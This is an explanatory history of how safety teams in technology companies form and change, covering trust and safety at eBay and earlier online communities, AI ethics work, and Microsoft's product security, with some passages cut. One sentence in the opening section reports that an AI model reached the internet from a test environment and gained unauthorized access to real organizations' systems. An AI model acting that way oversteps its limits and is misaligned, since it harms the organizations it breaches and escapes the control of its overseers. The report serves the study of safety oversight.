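# How safety teams in technology companies begin informally and change when they become departments

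## What safety teams do and how to judge their independence and authority

Most large technology companies have a safety function, made up of the people whose job is to prevent the company's products from harming users or others. Their titles vary with the product and the decade, and include fraud investigator, content moderator, security engineer and AI ethics researcher. Few companies planned such teams from the start. Volunteers, customer service staff, a few worried engineers or a research group usually did the work first, and managers built a department around it after a crisis, a period of fast growth or a new law. Becoming a department gives a safety team salaries and written rules, but it can also make the team less independent, because its managers may be responsible for the products it has to check.

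### Four kinds of safety work

Trust and safety is the function that sets and enforces rules against abuse by a service's users, including fraud, harassment and illegal content. The term came into use between 1999 and 2010, according to *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, published by TSPA, the field's professional association, and the early teams dealt mostly with abuse such as scams, phishing and spam. In a typical case, a user reports a message that asks for a bank password. A reviewer compares it with the company's rules, removes it and decides whether to close the sender's account. Nearly every platform company now has a trust and safety team, according to *‘Trust and safety’*, an article in *Socio-Economic Review*.

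Product security teams find and fix flaws that attackers could use in what a company sells. The *PSIRT Maturity Document*, published by FIRST, an international association of security response teams, distinguishes them from the teams that protect a company's own infrastructure. Much of the work begins when someone reports a flaw. An engineer decides whether the report describes a real vulnerability, reproduces it, plans the release of a fix and tells customers. FIRST's *Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) Services Framework* lists these steps as separate services.

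An AI ethics team, which many companies call a responsible AI team, examines AI products for harms such as bias and unfair treatment. Its most familiar task is fairness testing. For example, an analyst runs a hiring filter on applications from men and women with similar qualifications and checks whether the filter rejects one group more often.

AI safety teams work to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent severe harm from them. Part of the job is reading records of test runs for behaviour nobody asked for. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, scanned roughly 141,000 such records. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the company found three cases, later four, in which a model had reached the internet from a test environment and gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

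A team's name is a poor guide to its work. For example, some people who test AI products for bias belong to a trust and safety department.

### Informal work and institutionalized work

Informal safety work depends on the initiative of someone who notices a problem, has spare time and knows whom to call. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI products. It found this pattern in the older studies, where developers came across bias by chance or began a fairness check in "water cooler conversations". Studies from 2023 onward more often describe set procedures and specialist jobs.

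Institutionalization is the change from work done on personal initiative to work with a budget, staff, written rules and a place in the hierarchy. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) defines it a little more strictly, as standard processes that come from the top of a company and systematically shape behaviour, together with reusable technical tools. A rough practical test is whether the work continues after the person who started it leaves. Companies seldom make the whole change at once, and a team may have a full staff years before any rule requires a product manager to consult it.

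### Five questions to ask of a safety team

An organization chart shows that a safety team exists. Five further questions help to establish what its position is worth.

| Question | What it measures | Weak position | Strong position |
|---|---|---|---|
| To whom does the team report? | Independence | The executive whose product it reviews | The board, or an executive with no launch to defend |
| Can it stop a launch, and who can overrule it? | Authority | It can only advise | It can stop a launch, and only the top of the company can overrule it, in writing |
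| Who controls its staff, money or computing power? | Independence | The product group | Someone outside the product group |
| Can it speak to the board or the public? | Independence | Only through its managers | Directly, including when it disagrees |
| Is its mission still the one it began with? | Mission drift | It counts completed reviews | It tracks the harm it exists to prevent |

Independence here means how far a team can reach and state its own conclusions without the people it checks controlling its staff, its money or what it says. Other professions have long set similar conditions for independence. NASA's *IV&V Overview*, which describes the agency's independent checks of its software, uses a definition from the engineering body IEEE that covers technical, managerial and financial independence. In practice, this means a separate team with its own managers and budget. The model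 for internal auditors in The IIA's *Governing the Internal Audit Function* adds that they answer to the governing body and stay independent of management. For teams that study AI systems, independence also depends on access to computing power, because researchers cannot run their experiments without chips.

Authority is the power to delay, change or stop a product, and it is weaker when others can easily overrule the decision. A team can have authority without independence, as when a reviewer can veto a product but depends on the head of product for promotion. An outside auditor may be independent enough to publish any finding but have no power to stop a product.

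For decades, NASA's safety offices had too little independence and authority. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress required the agency to create separate safety offices, but their funding remained tied to the programs they oversaw. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority and independence from those programs. NASA opened an office that year, but its head did not get direct authority, and safety work across the agency still depended on other programs for money. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety function one of three "keys" needed to certify a flight, so that it could block any launch. The shuttle Columbia broke up the following February. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) called the third key an imperfect solution but held that an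 independent function should have the power to shut down flight preparations.

Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a written power to stop an activity as unproven until somebody has used or tested it. They cite the Swiss financial regulator, which held broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never used the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023. They also warn against counting stops, because frequent stops may reflect either alert reviewers or careless work at earlier stages. The number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them is more informative.

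Most AI developers offer little on these points in their *safety frameworks*, the published policies that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards those abilities require. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded a set of these frameworks, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored above 25% for a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety; each received 90%. The grades cover only what is in the documents, so a company could have a capable risk officer whom its framework never mentions, or a well-described committee that has never objected to anything.

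Mission drift, a gradual change in what a team is for, is the hardest of the three to judge because a team's mission should change when the harms do. Trust and safety teams that once only removed bad content now help write the policies that govern a company's products, which few people would call a loss. Drift is troubling when a team moves from preventing harm to showing compliance. Ahlawat and colleagues describe one way this can happen. AI ethics workers, who had little power over products, made headway by presenting their requests as regulatory compliance or quality control, but they struggled to get attention for concerns that fitted neither description.

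### Formal structure and decoupling

Cynicism may explain why a company would pay for a safety team and then give it no power, but sociology has a better general explanation. The usual theory of organizations held that companies create offices and procedures to coordinate work efficiently. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) proposed that organizations also adopt the offices, policies and professions that the surrounding society regards as proper. Doing so brings them legitimacy, meaning outside acceptance that they are properly run, and with it resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the new office improves the work. Meyer and Rowan called the shared beliefs behind such structures "myths". In one of their examples, organizations added safety and pollution programs and professionals as these subjects became public issues with their own laws and professions.

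The effect is strongest where outsiders cannot easily judge results. For example, a school's results are much harder to appraise than a car. Safety work is also hard to judge because its result is harm that did not happen.

Structures adopted for legitimacy often conflict with daily work. Organizations then tend to keep the structure, let practice diverge from it and avoid inspections that would expose the difference, a pattern called *decoupling*. Meyer and Rowan did not regard it as fraud. In their account, committed staff often compensate for the gap informally, out of public view, and sincerely believe in the structure.

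Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, later distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, people do not follow the policy. In means–ends decoupling, they follow it, but their compliance has little connection with the policy's goal. Bromley and Powell consider means–ends decoupling more prevalent and consequential today, because growing demands for accountability push organizations to align practice with policy. They expect it to complicate internal structures, cause constant reform, and divert resources from core goals. It is more likely when outcomes are hard to measure and when employees champion an outside cause, and both conditions usually apply to safety teams.

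### An invented launch review

Suppose a company runs a marketplace for second-hand goods and wants to add private messages between buyers and sellers. Its policy requires the five-person safety team to review the feature and sign a form before launch.

In the first year the company launches 60 features. Product managers file their forms late, and the head of product grants exceptions to protect launch dates. The safety team signs 20 forms before launch and 25 afterwards, and never sees the other 15. Private messaging launches under an exception. Two weeks later a reviewer points out that fraudsters can use it to persuade buyers to pay by bank transfer, outside the marketplace's payment protection. The company has a review policy but mostly does not follow it, which is called policy–practice decoupling. Anyone with access to the signature dates and launch dates can detect this by comparing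 them.

Then a newspaper reports on the exceptions. The chief executive abolishes them, and engineers change the release software to block any feature without a signature. To keep up with 60 reviews a year, the safety team writes a checklist of 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether the feature has a report button and whether the manager has filed a risk assessment. Every feature now gets its signature before launch. A new version of private messaging lets users send payment links. It passes all 30 items because none concerns payments outside the marketplace, and fraud losses double.

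That is means–ends decoupling, and an investigator could not detect it by comparing dates. They would need the fraud losses before and after the launch, and a record of how many features the reviews had changed. The company may well make things worse when it responds by adding 20 items to the checklist, hiring a coordinator, rewriting the checklist every quarter, and moving two investigators from tracing fraud rings to processing forms.

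During the first year the team lacked authority because the head of product could overrule it at will. A year later it had authority, but its mission had drifted from stopping fraud to completing reviews. The rule that gave the team authority contributed to this drift, because rules that software can enforce tend to use questions that are quick to answer.

### Institutional entrepreneurs

Someone has to start a safety practice before a company has any rule about it. Sociologists call such people *institutional entrepreneurs*. *How actors change institutions*, by Battilana, Leca and Boxenbaum, traces the idea to Paul DiMaggio in 1988. He was describing "organized actors with sufficient resources", a description that hardly fits a junior engineer with a safety concern. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, by Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), nevertheless applies the idea to AI ethics workers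 who had neither formal authority nor much support from above. The two uses are compatible if resources can include expertise, allies, a good reputation or a recent scandal.

Institutional entrepreneurs work by persuasion. They identify a failing in the organization, argue that a particular change would correct it, and gather colleagues who want the same change, often for their own reasons. At the marketplace, an engineer might count the fraud complaints that mention private messages, take the total to the finance department, and find an ally there who wants payment links on the checklist. Until the company adopts the new practice, it depends on that engineer's standing and willingness to take risks, and it can end if the engineer resigns or the company reorganizes. Institutional entrepreneurs therefore have good reason to want formal rules, even though formal rules make decoupling possible.

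### Limits of the evidence

Much of what outsiders know about safety teams comes from resignations and leaks. These overrepresent conflict, because employees who leave over a dispute have a reason to explain it publicly and satisfied colleagues rarely make statements. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Employees who stay can be worried too. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Both men chose to speak, and neither remark shows how an ordinary launch review goes. A review that works leaves little public trace, because the product is changed in response to the reviewer's objection before anyone outside sees it.

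Company statements err in the other direction by overstating how much of a team's work continues. Executives who dissolve a team have good reason to say that its work will continue elsewhere. Meyer and Rowan predicted that the more an organization relied on its structure for legitimacy, the more elaborate its displays of confidence would be. NASA officials told the Columbia investigators in briefings that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the investigators concluded that these briefings "did not reflect reality".

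Confidentiality agreements hide much of the remaining evidence. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many of the others declined, citing non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or privacy, or giving no reason. Their experiences may have been better or worse than those of the people interviewed.

The academic research has a related weakness, because most of it relies on interviews. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, of which 106 used interviews, three used contextual inquiry (observing people at work), and two ran controlled experiments. About 80% included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Researchers therefore know much less about what happens in the meetings where companies decide whether to launch than about how American practitioners describe their jobs.

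## Volunteers, customer service and eBay's first trust and safety department, 1979 to 2007

People enforced rules online for about twenty years before any company had a department called trust and safety. In the 1980s and early 1990s most of them were users, hobbyists or volunteers, and on some services the users voted on the rules. In the second half of the 1990s commercial websites gave the job to customer service staff, and the auction site eBay later built a central department for it. *From Community Governance to Customer Service and Back Again* (Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci, 2023) calls the older arrangement community governance and the newer one the customer service model, in which professionals decide what behaviour is acceptable, with little input from users. Ethan Zuckerman helped to bring in the newer model by building the content moderation department at the website Tripod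 from 1995 to 1999, and he and Rajendra-Nicolucci describe their history as "opinionated and personal".

### Usenet, LambdaMOO and the bulletin boards

In 1979, Tom Truscott and Jim Ellis, graduate students at Duke University, created Usenet, a network of discussion groups that worked by copying files between computers. Until 1984 the software offered no way to moderate a group. Readers protected themselves with a "killfile", a list of people and topics that their own software hid from them.

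Users also had a large say in which groups existed. Anyone who wanted a new group posted a "request for discussion" with a rationale and a charter, and people voted after at least three weeks of debate. The group needed a two-thirds majority and at least 100 more votes in favour than against. The administrators who ran the servers had the final power to create a group, but strong norms of democratic participation gave the votes weight.

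Those norms depended on newcomers learning them. Experienced users complained every September, when new students got access and didn't yet know the norms. In September 1993 AOL, a commercial online service, began giving Usenet access to millions of its customers, and one user called it "the September that never ended". Automated abuse was even harder to handle. A user called Serdar Argic ran a program that answered any mention of Turkey or Armenia, including posts about Thanksgiving turkey, with long denials of the Armenian genocide. It posted about 100 messages a day. Administrators could have cancelled them all, but Usenet's users regarded cancelling another person's posts as censorship. One administrator eventually set up a newsgroup that cancelled Argic's posts only for people who subscribed to it.

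Some administrators abandoned this restraint when Usenet's norms failed to stop advertising. After the law firm Canter and Siegel posted an advertisement for immigration services in 5,500 newsgroups, these administrators began campaigns to block prolific spammers, which they had always been able to do. Others protested that Usenet's norms forbade it.

LambdaMOO was a text-based virtual world that the researcher Pavel Curtis built at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in 1990. Users talked to each other in virtual rooms and wrote code to add new rooms and objects. Curtis and a few other administrators, known as "wizards", settled disputes until early 1993, when Curtis announced that the wizards were leaving the "discipline/manners/arbitration business" to the users. He proposed no other procedure for settling disputes, and most users ignored the announcement for a few months.

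In March 1993 a user called Mr. Bungle used a program called a "voodoo doll" to make other people's characters act without their consent. Mr. Bungle targeted female-presenting users and forced their characters into violent and sexual scenes. Users debated the case at length on the main mailing list and came to favor expulsion, and a wizard deleted the account.

The case pushed users to write procedures, although some of them were anarchists or libertarians who wanted no legal system. Under these procedures, known as Lambda Law, users could petition for changes to the virtual world, and mediation dealt with conflicts between them. By 1996 they had approved 44 petitions, including the one that established mediation. LambdaMOO had moved from improvised decisions to written rules after a crisis, as companies later did, but its users wrote the rules. The system still depended on the goodwill of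 the wizards, who controlled the code and the database.

A bulletin board was usually a home computer connected to a few modems. Its system operator, or sysop, could delete any message and ban any caller, and callers had no vote. But dissatisfied callers could leave, often for another board in the same area code, and many boards relied on users' dues or donations, so sysops paid attention to what callers wanted. Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci cite the historian Kevin Driscoll's example of TARDIS, a board that four friends ran as a hobby in Terre Haute, Indiana. It opened an area for women only and kept its software simple enough for blind callers' screen readers.

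CompuServe, one of the large commercial services, made sysops contractors, paying them according to the traffic on their forums and leaving the management largely to them. Some hired deputies and paid them in free connection time or a share of the earnings, and others did as little as they could. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, once a CompuServe sysop, observed that sysops often intervened thoughtfully, borrowing ideas such as due process from ordinary law. They had a financial reason to be fair, because users who thought a forum unjust would leave and the sysop would lose income. That incentive protected the majority better than it protected someone most of the forum wanted gone.

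### AOL's Community Leaders

AOL also relied on volunteers, but it managed them much like employees. Its predecessor, QuantumLink, used volunteer "guides" from its launch in 1985, and AOL formally established the Community Leader Program in the early 1990s. Community leaders hosted chat rooms, watched over message boards and file libraries, answered customers' questions and taught online classes. Their special accounts let them restrict disruptive chat and hide posts. At its peak the program had an estimated 14,000 volunteers, about 350 of them teenage minors.

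In return they received free accounts. These could save a heavy user hundreds of dollars a month while AOL charged by the hour, but became worth much less in 1996, when the company switched to a flat monthly fee. That fall AOL announced it would start charging guides $5 a month. Brian Williams, who had volunteered for several thousand hours, organized a strike, and AOL removed him from his role. "They fired me to shut me up," Williams said in InternetNews' *AOL Volunteers Sue For Back Wages*. He had also become disillusioned as AOL filled its community forums with advertising. AOL did not return the outlet's calls.

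In 1999 seven volunteers asked the US Labor Department to decide whether the program violated the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal wage law. InternetNews' *AOL Faces Labor Investigation* put the number of community leaders at more than 10,000. In May, about six weeks after the first reports of an investigation, Williams and another former volunteer, Kelly Hallisey, filed a class action for back wages in federal court in Manhattan. Their lawyer, Leon Greenberg, estimated that AOL could owe as much as $20 million.

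Greenberg argued that federal labour law does not let people volunteer for a for-profit business, so AOL could not simply reply that the community leaders had offered to work for nothing. The dispute was about whether they were doing a job or enjoying a hobby. *Aol Case*, from the Harvard course Technologies and Politics of Control, lists the plaintiffs' evidence that AOL required a three-month training program, timecards for shifts, at least four hours of work a week, and a detailed report on each shift.

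All of these requirements had a practical purpose. Someone had to be in a chat room when it opened, and thousands of moderators would not apply the same rules in the same way without training. But the requirements also showed that AOL was selecting moderators and scheduling and checking their work, as an employer does, without putting them on the payroll. The free accounts added to the problem, because a benefit worth hundreds of dollars a month, given in exchange for hours worked, looks much like a wage. If AOL had let users help whenever they liked, its moderators would have been less dependable, but it would have had a better legal defence.

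AOL responded by taking work away from the volunteers. By 2000 nearly all of them had lost the right to edit content, and they no longer provided customer service or technical support. Supervisors in many forums became more relaxed about shifts and paperwork. The Labor Department closed its investigation in 2001 without reaching a conclusion. AOL ended the program on June 8, 2005, and offered the remaining volunteers 12 months of free service.

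The lawsuit outlasted the program. The court certified it as a class action in February 2008. In February 2010 it gave preliminary approval to a settlement of $15 million, three quarters of Greenberg's highest estimate, and it gave final approval in May. Because the parties settled, no court ruled that the community leaders had been employees, but the case showed that running a large, disciplined moderation force without wages could cost a company millions of dollars.

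### Tripod's abuse team and Craigslist's founder

Most new websites of the mid-1990s began with no moderators. Tripod started as an online magazine for recent college graduates and added free personal homepages as an afterthought. By the late 1990s those pages had made it one of the ten busiest sites on the web. Users also filled them with pornography, violent images and pirated software, which surprised the people running the company.

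Zuckerman, who was not a lawyer, wrote Tripod's terms of service in late 1995. He wanted to tell users what the site prohibited and create some form of due process before staff began deleting homepages and closing accounts in bulk. An "abuse" team in the customer service department did this work, and figured out much of the job as it went. When users uploaded images of child sexual abuse, the FBI asked Tripod not to send it the images by email, because that raised the question of whether the company's and the bureau's servers were transmitting illegal material. Instead, an employee occasionally drove stacks of floppy disks 150 miles to the nearest FBI field office.

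Craig Newmark, who founded the classified advertising site Craigslist in 1995, handled its customer service himself. For several years he answered most of the emails and passed the cases he felt uncomfortable handling to the company's lawyer, Nicole Wong. Because he both read the complaints and ran the site, he had authority that few later safety managers would have. But he was not independent of the business, and the arrangement could last only as long as one person could keep up with the email. Wong later worked at Google, where customer support staff at first answered questions with hardly any content rules beyond those on copyright and child pornography.

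Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci found the same improvisation much later at the video-meeting company Zoom, which expanded and formalized its trust and safety team when the pandemic brought a surge in new users in 2020. Zoom staff wrote that such teams are "most often born in a crisis", when a company uses whoever it can find to deal with something that has already gone wrong.

### Why companies dropped community governance

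Some of Tripod's first programmers had come from the community-governed virtual worlds, so they knew of alternatives, but they still adopted the customer service model without questioning it. Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci offer four reasons for the change.

One factor was scale. LambdaMOO had a few hundred regular participants, and an active newsgroup might have had 50 to 200 frequent posters. The number of internet users rose from an estimated 2.6 million in 1990 to 44.4 million in 1995 and 412.8 million in 2000. Asking people to help write the rules seemed impractical when thousands of new users were arriving every day.

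Venture capitalists who invested in Tripod wanted to know whether it could grow cheaply. Moderating with a small team or a contractor showed that it could, while involving users in governance risked making the business too expensive.

The companies also worried about legal liability. Before 1996, a site that published its users' material could not be confident that courts wouldn't hold it responsible for defamation. Section 230, enacted that year, gave such sites broad protection, but they still needed people to respond quickly to copyright complaints and images of child abuse. Tech Policy Press' *learning from the past to shape the future* credits the law with the legal certainty that allowed websites to build teams and enforce content policies. The two accounts are compatible if fear of lawsuits led companies to hire professionals and legal protection then made it safer to hire more.

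The last reason is anonymity. Before 1990, a person online could assume almost everyone else was a student, a recent graduate or a technical employee at a university in a wealthy country. By the late 1990s, a website's users might have nothing in common except the website, and it was unclear whether such a group could govern itself.

The paper leaves open whether these four reasons are enough, and Wikipedia is a good test of them. Its volunteers write and enforce rules on an enormous site, many under pseudonyms, so neither size nor anonymity makes community governance impossible. But Wikipedia has no venture investors, and its volunteers share one fairly narrow project, unlike people building personal homepages. Commercial pressure and the lack of a common purpose therefore probably mattered more than the number of users alone.

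LambdaMOO users who disliked a decision could at least argue about the rule behind it. Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci think that professional teams face a crisis of legitimacy because users have no such chance. They cite research by the legal scholars Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler, which found that people suspended from Facebook and Twitter were less likely to break the rules again if they considered the process fair. This supports fair procedures, but a company can provide those through explanations and appeals, without giving users a vote.

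### eBay's Feedback Forum and the SafeHarbor program

eBay tried to keep the idea of community after it became a large company. Pierre Omidyar started the site in 1995 under the name AuctionWeb and modelled it on communities like Usenet, according to Guarna, de Keulenaar and colleagues (2025), in *Histories and Ruptures in Platform Governance*. Strangers sent each other cash or cheques through the post and hoped that the goods would arrive. Omidyar did not want to spend his time arbitrating their disputes, so in February 1996 he opened the Feedback Forum, where buyers and sellers rated each other in public. Some people were dishonest everywhere, he told users in a letter, "But here, those people can't hide."

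The site subtracted each user's negative ratings from the positive ones and showed the result beside the username. A pair of sunglasses marked new or recently changed names, and coloured stars marked high scores. The system cost eBay little and gave sellers who wanted to stay in business a reason not to cheat. But the scores were easy to misread. A seller with 480 positive and 20 negative ratings would score 460, while a seller with 100 positive ratings and no negative ones would score only 100, even though one in 25 of the first seller's ratings was negative. Friends could also inflate each other's scores until eBay allowed ratings only after a transaction. Even then, a cheated buyer might not leave a negative rating for fear of getting one in return.

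For *In Community We Trust*, Boyd (2002) interviewed eBay executives in August 1999 and found that they still presented the community as the main protection against fraud. The company had no systematic way to spot shill bidding, in which a seller or an accomplice bids on the seller's own item to raise the price. eBay relied on users to notice and report it.

eBay was meanwhile adding protections that did not depend on users watching each other. In a 1999 press release it introduced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program" that included customer support and easy access to escrow, a service that holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. SafeHarbor also included free insurance of up to $200 per purchase, with a $25 deductible, and a plan to verify users' identities. In eBay's usage, as TSPA explains, "trust" meant trust between users and trust in the company, and "safety" meant keeping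 users safe.

Users still had some influence. By complaining on the bulletin boards, they persuaded eBay to reduce a proposed fee, and their opposition there was one reason the company delayed identity checks planned for March 1999 by months. But they had no vote, and some resented being called a community without one. One discussion thread was titled "If eBay's a community, where's the voting booth?", and a participant complained that the company used the sense of community "primarily for manipulation and public relations".

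Boyd thought eBay was a real community, though one based on commerce. He believed the new protections, insurance and escrow, made up for a lack of trust rather than building it, and he worried that they might weaken a system in which people behaved well to protect their reputations. His evidence was mostly executives' statements, message boards and his own trading, in which 98% of auctions had satisfied both sides. This evidence is more useful for understanding how eBay explained its safety to users than for judging which protection prevented more fraud.

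### A central department under Whitman

Meg Whitman became chief executive in 1998, and eBay went public that September. According to eBay's timeline, the shares were expected to trade at $18 and reached $53.50 on the first day. That year eBay also launched its Verified Rights Owner program, which its *At a Glance* describes as a way for owners of trademarks and other intellectual property to report infringing listings. Some trademark owners had alleged that at least half of the eBay items bearing their names were fakes. From then on, eBay enforced rules on behalf of outside businesses as well as its own buyers and sellers.

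Rob Chesnut, a former federal prosecutor, joined eBay's legal team in 1999. VoiceAmerica's *Robert Chestnut*, which misspells his name, says he founded the trust and safety operation later, so the phrase "trust and safety" described a program before a department. His earlier work had little to do with customer service. He had prosecuted bank robbers, kidnappers and Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Russia.

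Harvard Law School's *law supply demand* profiled Chesnut when he was eBay's deputy general counsel. Up to 6 million items were on sale at a time, and he said eBay could not possibly screen them all. His wife, Angela Malacari, led a team of investigators who worked with law enforcement to find fraudulent sellers. Users still supplied information. When one reported that people were selling lawn darts, a heavy garden toy that US regulators had banned in 1988, Chesnut arranged with them for eBay to link to a list of every product they had banned.

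Chesnut also took a narrow view of what eBay was entitled to do, saying that the 1996 communications law, which includes Section 230, "doesn't want eBay and others to edit sites". Tech Policy Press credits the same law with enabling companies to build moderation teams. A company's legal department could cite the law to justify either restraint or enforcement.

By 2004 eBay was enforcing rules about taste and history as well as fraud. That July D'Army Bailey, a Memphis judge who had founded the National Civil Rights Museum, tried to raise money for it by auctioning the bathtub in which Martin Luther King Jr.'s assassin had stood. The Trust and Safety department removed the listing under a policy against items that graphically portrayed violence or its victims and lacked substantial social, artistic or political value. Bailey asked the company to restore it.

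The request went to the "gray items group", a small committee of employees that considered unclear cases. Guarna and colleagues recount that one member objected to considering the seller's identity, because eBay judged items and not people, and an exception could lead to complicated inquiries into many other sellers. After hours of discussion, the group decided that the bathtub had "historic value" and could be sold. LambdaMOO's users had also argued at length over a hard case, but at eBay only employees took part in the discussion, and the seller had to wait for their answer. The decision showed that the department had authority over sellers, but it did not test whether the department could stop one of eBay's own products.

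The company meanwhile became more involved in the transactions themselves. It bought the payment service PayPal in October 2002, began covering qualifying PayPal purchases for up to $500 in late 2003, and raised the limit to $1,000 a year later. In early 2005 it opened a formal dispute procedure for buyers whose goods had not arrived. Omidyar had created feedback less than ten years earlier so that the company would not have to judge disputes, but later in 2005 eBay began using the dispute procedure to decide who could leave it. The company decided that users who ignored a request to resolve a dispute could not leave feedback for the other party.

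### Fraud and corporate pressure

Fraud is the most obvious explanation for this change. US authorities received about 100 complaints of online auction fraud in 1997 and nearly 11,000 in 2000. These totals cover every auction site and are not adjusted for the growth in trade, so they do not show that the average sale became riskier. But a low rate can still produce many victims. Whitman said in 1999 that 99.97% of eBay's users had a positive experience. The remaining 0.03% would have been more than 12,000 of the 42.4 million users registered by 2002.

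Most eBay users were dealing with someone they would never meet again. Community pressure works poorly on a seller who can abandon a bad reputation and register under a new name. The economic sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta therefore argued in *Cloud Empires* (2022) that eBay introduced rules "only begrudgingly", in response to market failures it could not otherwise fix.

Sales data from 1999 to 2007 give this argument some support. Within eBay's product categories, sales grew after the company adopted PayPal and again, by about 6%, after it introduced PayPal's fraud cover. A mediation service that helped buyers and sellers settle their own disputes had no measurable effect. These are before-and-after comparisons in a fast-growing market, so other changes in the same quarters may account for part of the growth. They also measure sales, which can rise without any fall in customers' losses to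 fraud.

Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, draws on internal and external company documents from 1995 to 2007 and argues instead that eBay built its system of control to meet the corporate pressures of turning from a startup into a public, multinational company. Omidyar had wanted users to govern themselves by watching each other, while Whitman wanted a centrally regulated "well-lit marketplace". In Guarna's account, the idea of trust and safety reconciled the two by presenting the company's surveillance of users as protection for them, which gave central control a moral justification that believers in online community could accept. The earlier paper by Guarna and colleagues names the outside interests involved, including regulators, other businesses and eBay's board.

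Fraud and corporate pressure increased in the same years, so timing does not show which better explains eBay's rules. The kinds of rules it made are more informative. Fraud explains insurance, payment protection and Malacari's investigators well, because buyers were losing money. It does not explain why eBay removed the bathtub, since the seller was a well-known judge and the buyer would have received exactly what the listing described. It also does not fully explain the program for rights owners, because trademark owners object to fakes even when buyers know what they are buying. Guarna's account explains these rules much better than Lehdonvirta's does.

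It is less convincing as a claim that user protection was only a cover for control. A buyer who got $500 back had received real protection, and eBay gained control over the transaction by providing it. The fraud argument also doesn't explain why employees alone had to make the decisions. eBay could have put a few elected sellers on the gray items group and still investigated fraud.

Users continued to do much of the work. In *Want to Understand What Ails the Modern Internet?*, republished by Gotcha Mobi, the journalist John Herrman called their part in running eBay a "large-scale offloading of labor", mostly limited to informing on one another. AOL's volunteers had also complained about unpaid work, but they had timecards they could use as evidence in court. eBay's users rated and reported each other whenever they liked, without the shifts or training that might have made them look like staff.

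Guarna calls eBay a laboratory whose approach to trust and safety spread to other major platforms. The people who had built it brought some of it to other companies themselves. Chesnut, for example, later spent almost four years as general counsel of the home-rental company Airbnb and became its chief ethics officer in late 2019.

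## Product security at Microsoft, from a marketing unit to a mandatory process

eBay's trust and safety department had authority over sellers, who were outsiders. A product security team has to persuade its own colleagues to change their work, often late in a project and at a cost to their schedule. At Microsoft around 2000, the few people who tried to do this could ask but not insist.

### A response team inside marketing

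When Steve Lipner joined Microsoft to run its security response team, it had only one other member, he told Infosecurity Magazine (*Microsoft's Steve Lipner*). The team became the Microsoft Security Response Center in 2000 and had five or six staff by that summer. They took reports of flaws in the company's software, pressed the product groups for fixes and told customers about them in security bulletins.

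Christopher Budd, who joined the center in April 2001, recalls in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* that it belonged to the marketing organization for Windows Server. The marketers saw the value of fixing flaws in their own product, and they let the center handle flaws in other Microsoft products as a favor to the rest of the company. Engineers in other groups often resisted. The center's staff kept a list of their excuses, such as "It's just a theoretical issue" and the claim that nobody would find the flaw because nobody had so far. The staff sometimes felt closer to the outside researchers who reported flaws than to their own colleagues. Budd later ran Microsoft's crisis communications on security, which is a reason to be cautious about his praise of what came next, but less so about these details, which embarrass the company.

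Another small team, the Secure Windows Initiative, began with two or three people who were supposed to review all the code in Windows and report the security bugs. Lipner, who took charge of it in 2001, called this "a completely naive approach". In a collection of memories that Microsoft published in 2022, one member, Michael Howard, wrote that working with one development team at a time went well but could not reach enough teams. Developers kept asking the same questions, so he and a colleague, David LeBlanc, answered them in a book, *Writing Secure Code*.

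### From the 2001 worms to a halt in Windows development

In 2001, Microsoft products were attacked by Code Red and Nimda, two worms (programs that spread between computers on their own). The attacks led some customers to reconsider using the company's web server, and Budd says they pushed the response center to breaking point. At one stage in the early 2000s, Microsoft had to bus engineers to its customer support call center to help with the volume of calls, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Untold Story Behind Security Development Lifecycle*.

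The remedy came from .NET, a much smaller product for building applications. In October 2001 its security team asked Howard to look at some bugs it had found. The findings led the .NET group to pause development, train everybody in security and search for more bugs. The group had a few hundred developers, while the software security director Glenn Pittaway called Windows a "9,000-person supertanker", and people at first thought it ridiculous to try the same thing there. Lipner took the idea to his director and then to a vice president. "Nobody had ever said yes, but nobody had ever said no," he recalled, and Windows development was suddenly stopping too.

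Craig Mundie, an executive who reported to Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, was meanwhile preparing a plan for the whole company. In December Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Gates and gave him a copy of the book, which Gates read by the following Monday. On January 15, 2002, Gates sent all employees the Trustworthy Computing memo, in which he wrote that when faced with a choice between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". Howard and Lipner were institutional entrepreneurs with unusually good resources: a recent crisis, a successful trial on .NET, and a chairman who had read the book.

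Windows developers stopped their normal work in February and March. *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (Olavsrud, 2002) reported Gates's account of the costs. The halt involved more than 8,500 engineers, took nearly twice the planned 30 days, and cost over $100 million. Lipner remembers it as chaotic, with the trainers only one step ahead of the developers. He came to see the attempt to train ordinary developers as penetration testers, who look for flaws by attacking a product, as one of their biggest mistakes, because most of them were never going to be good at it.

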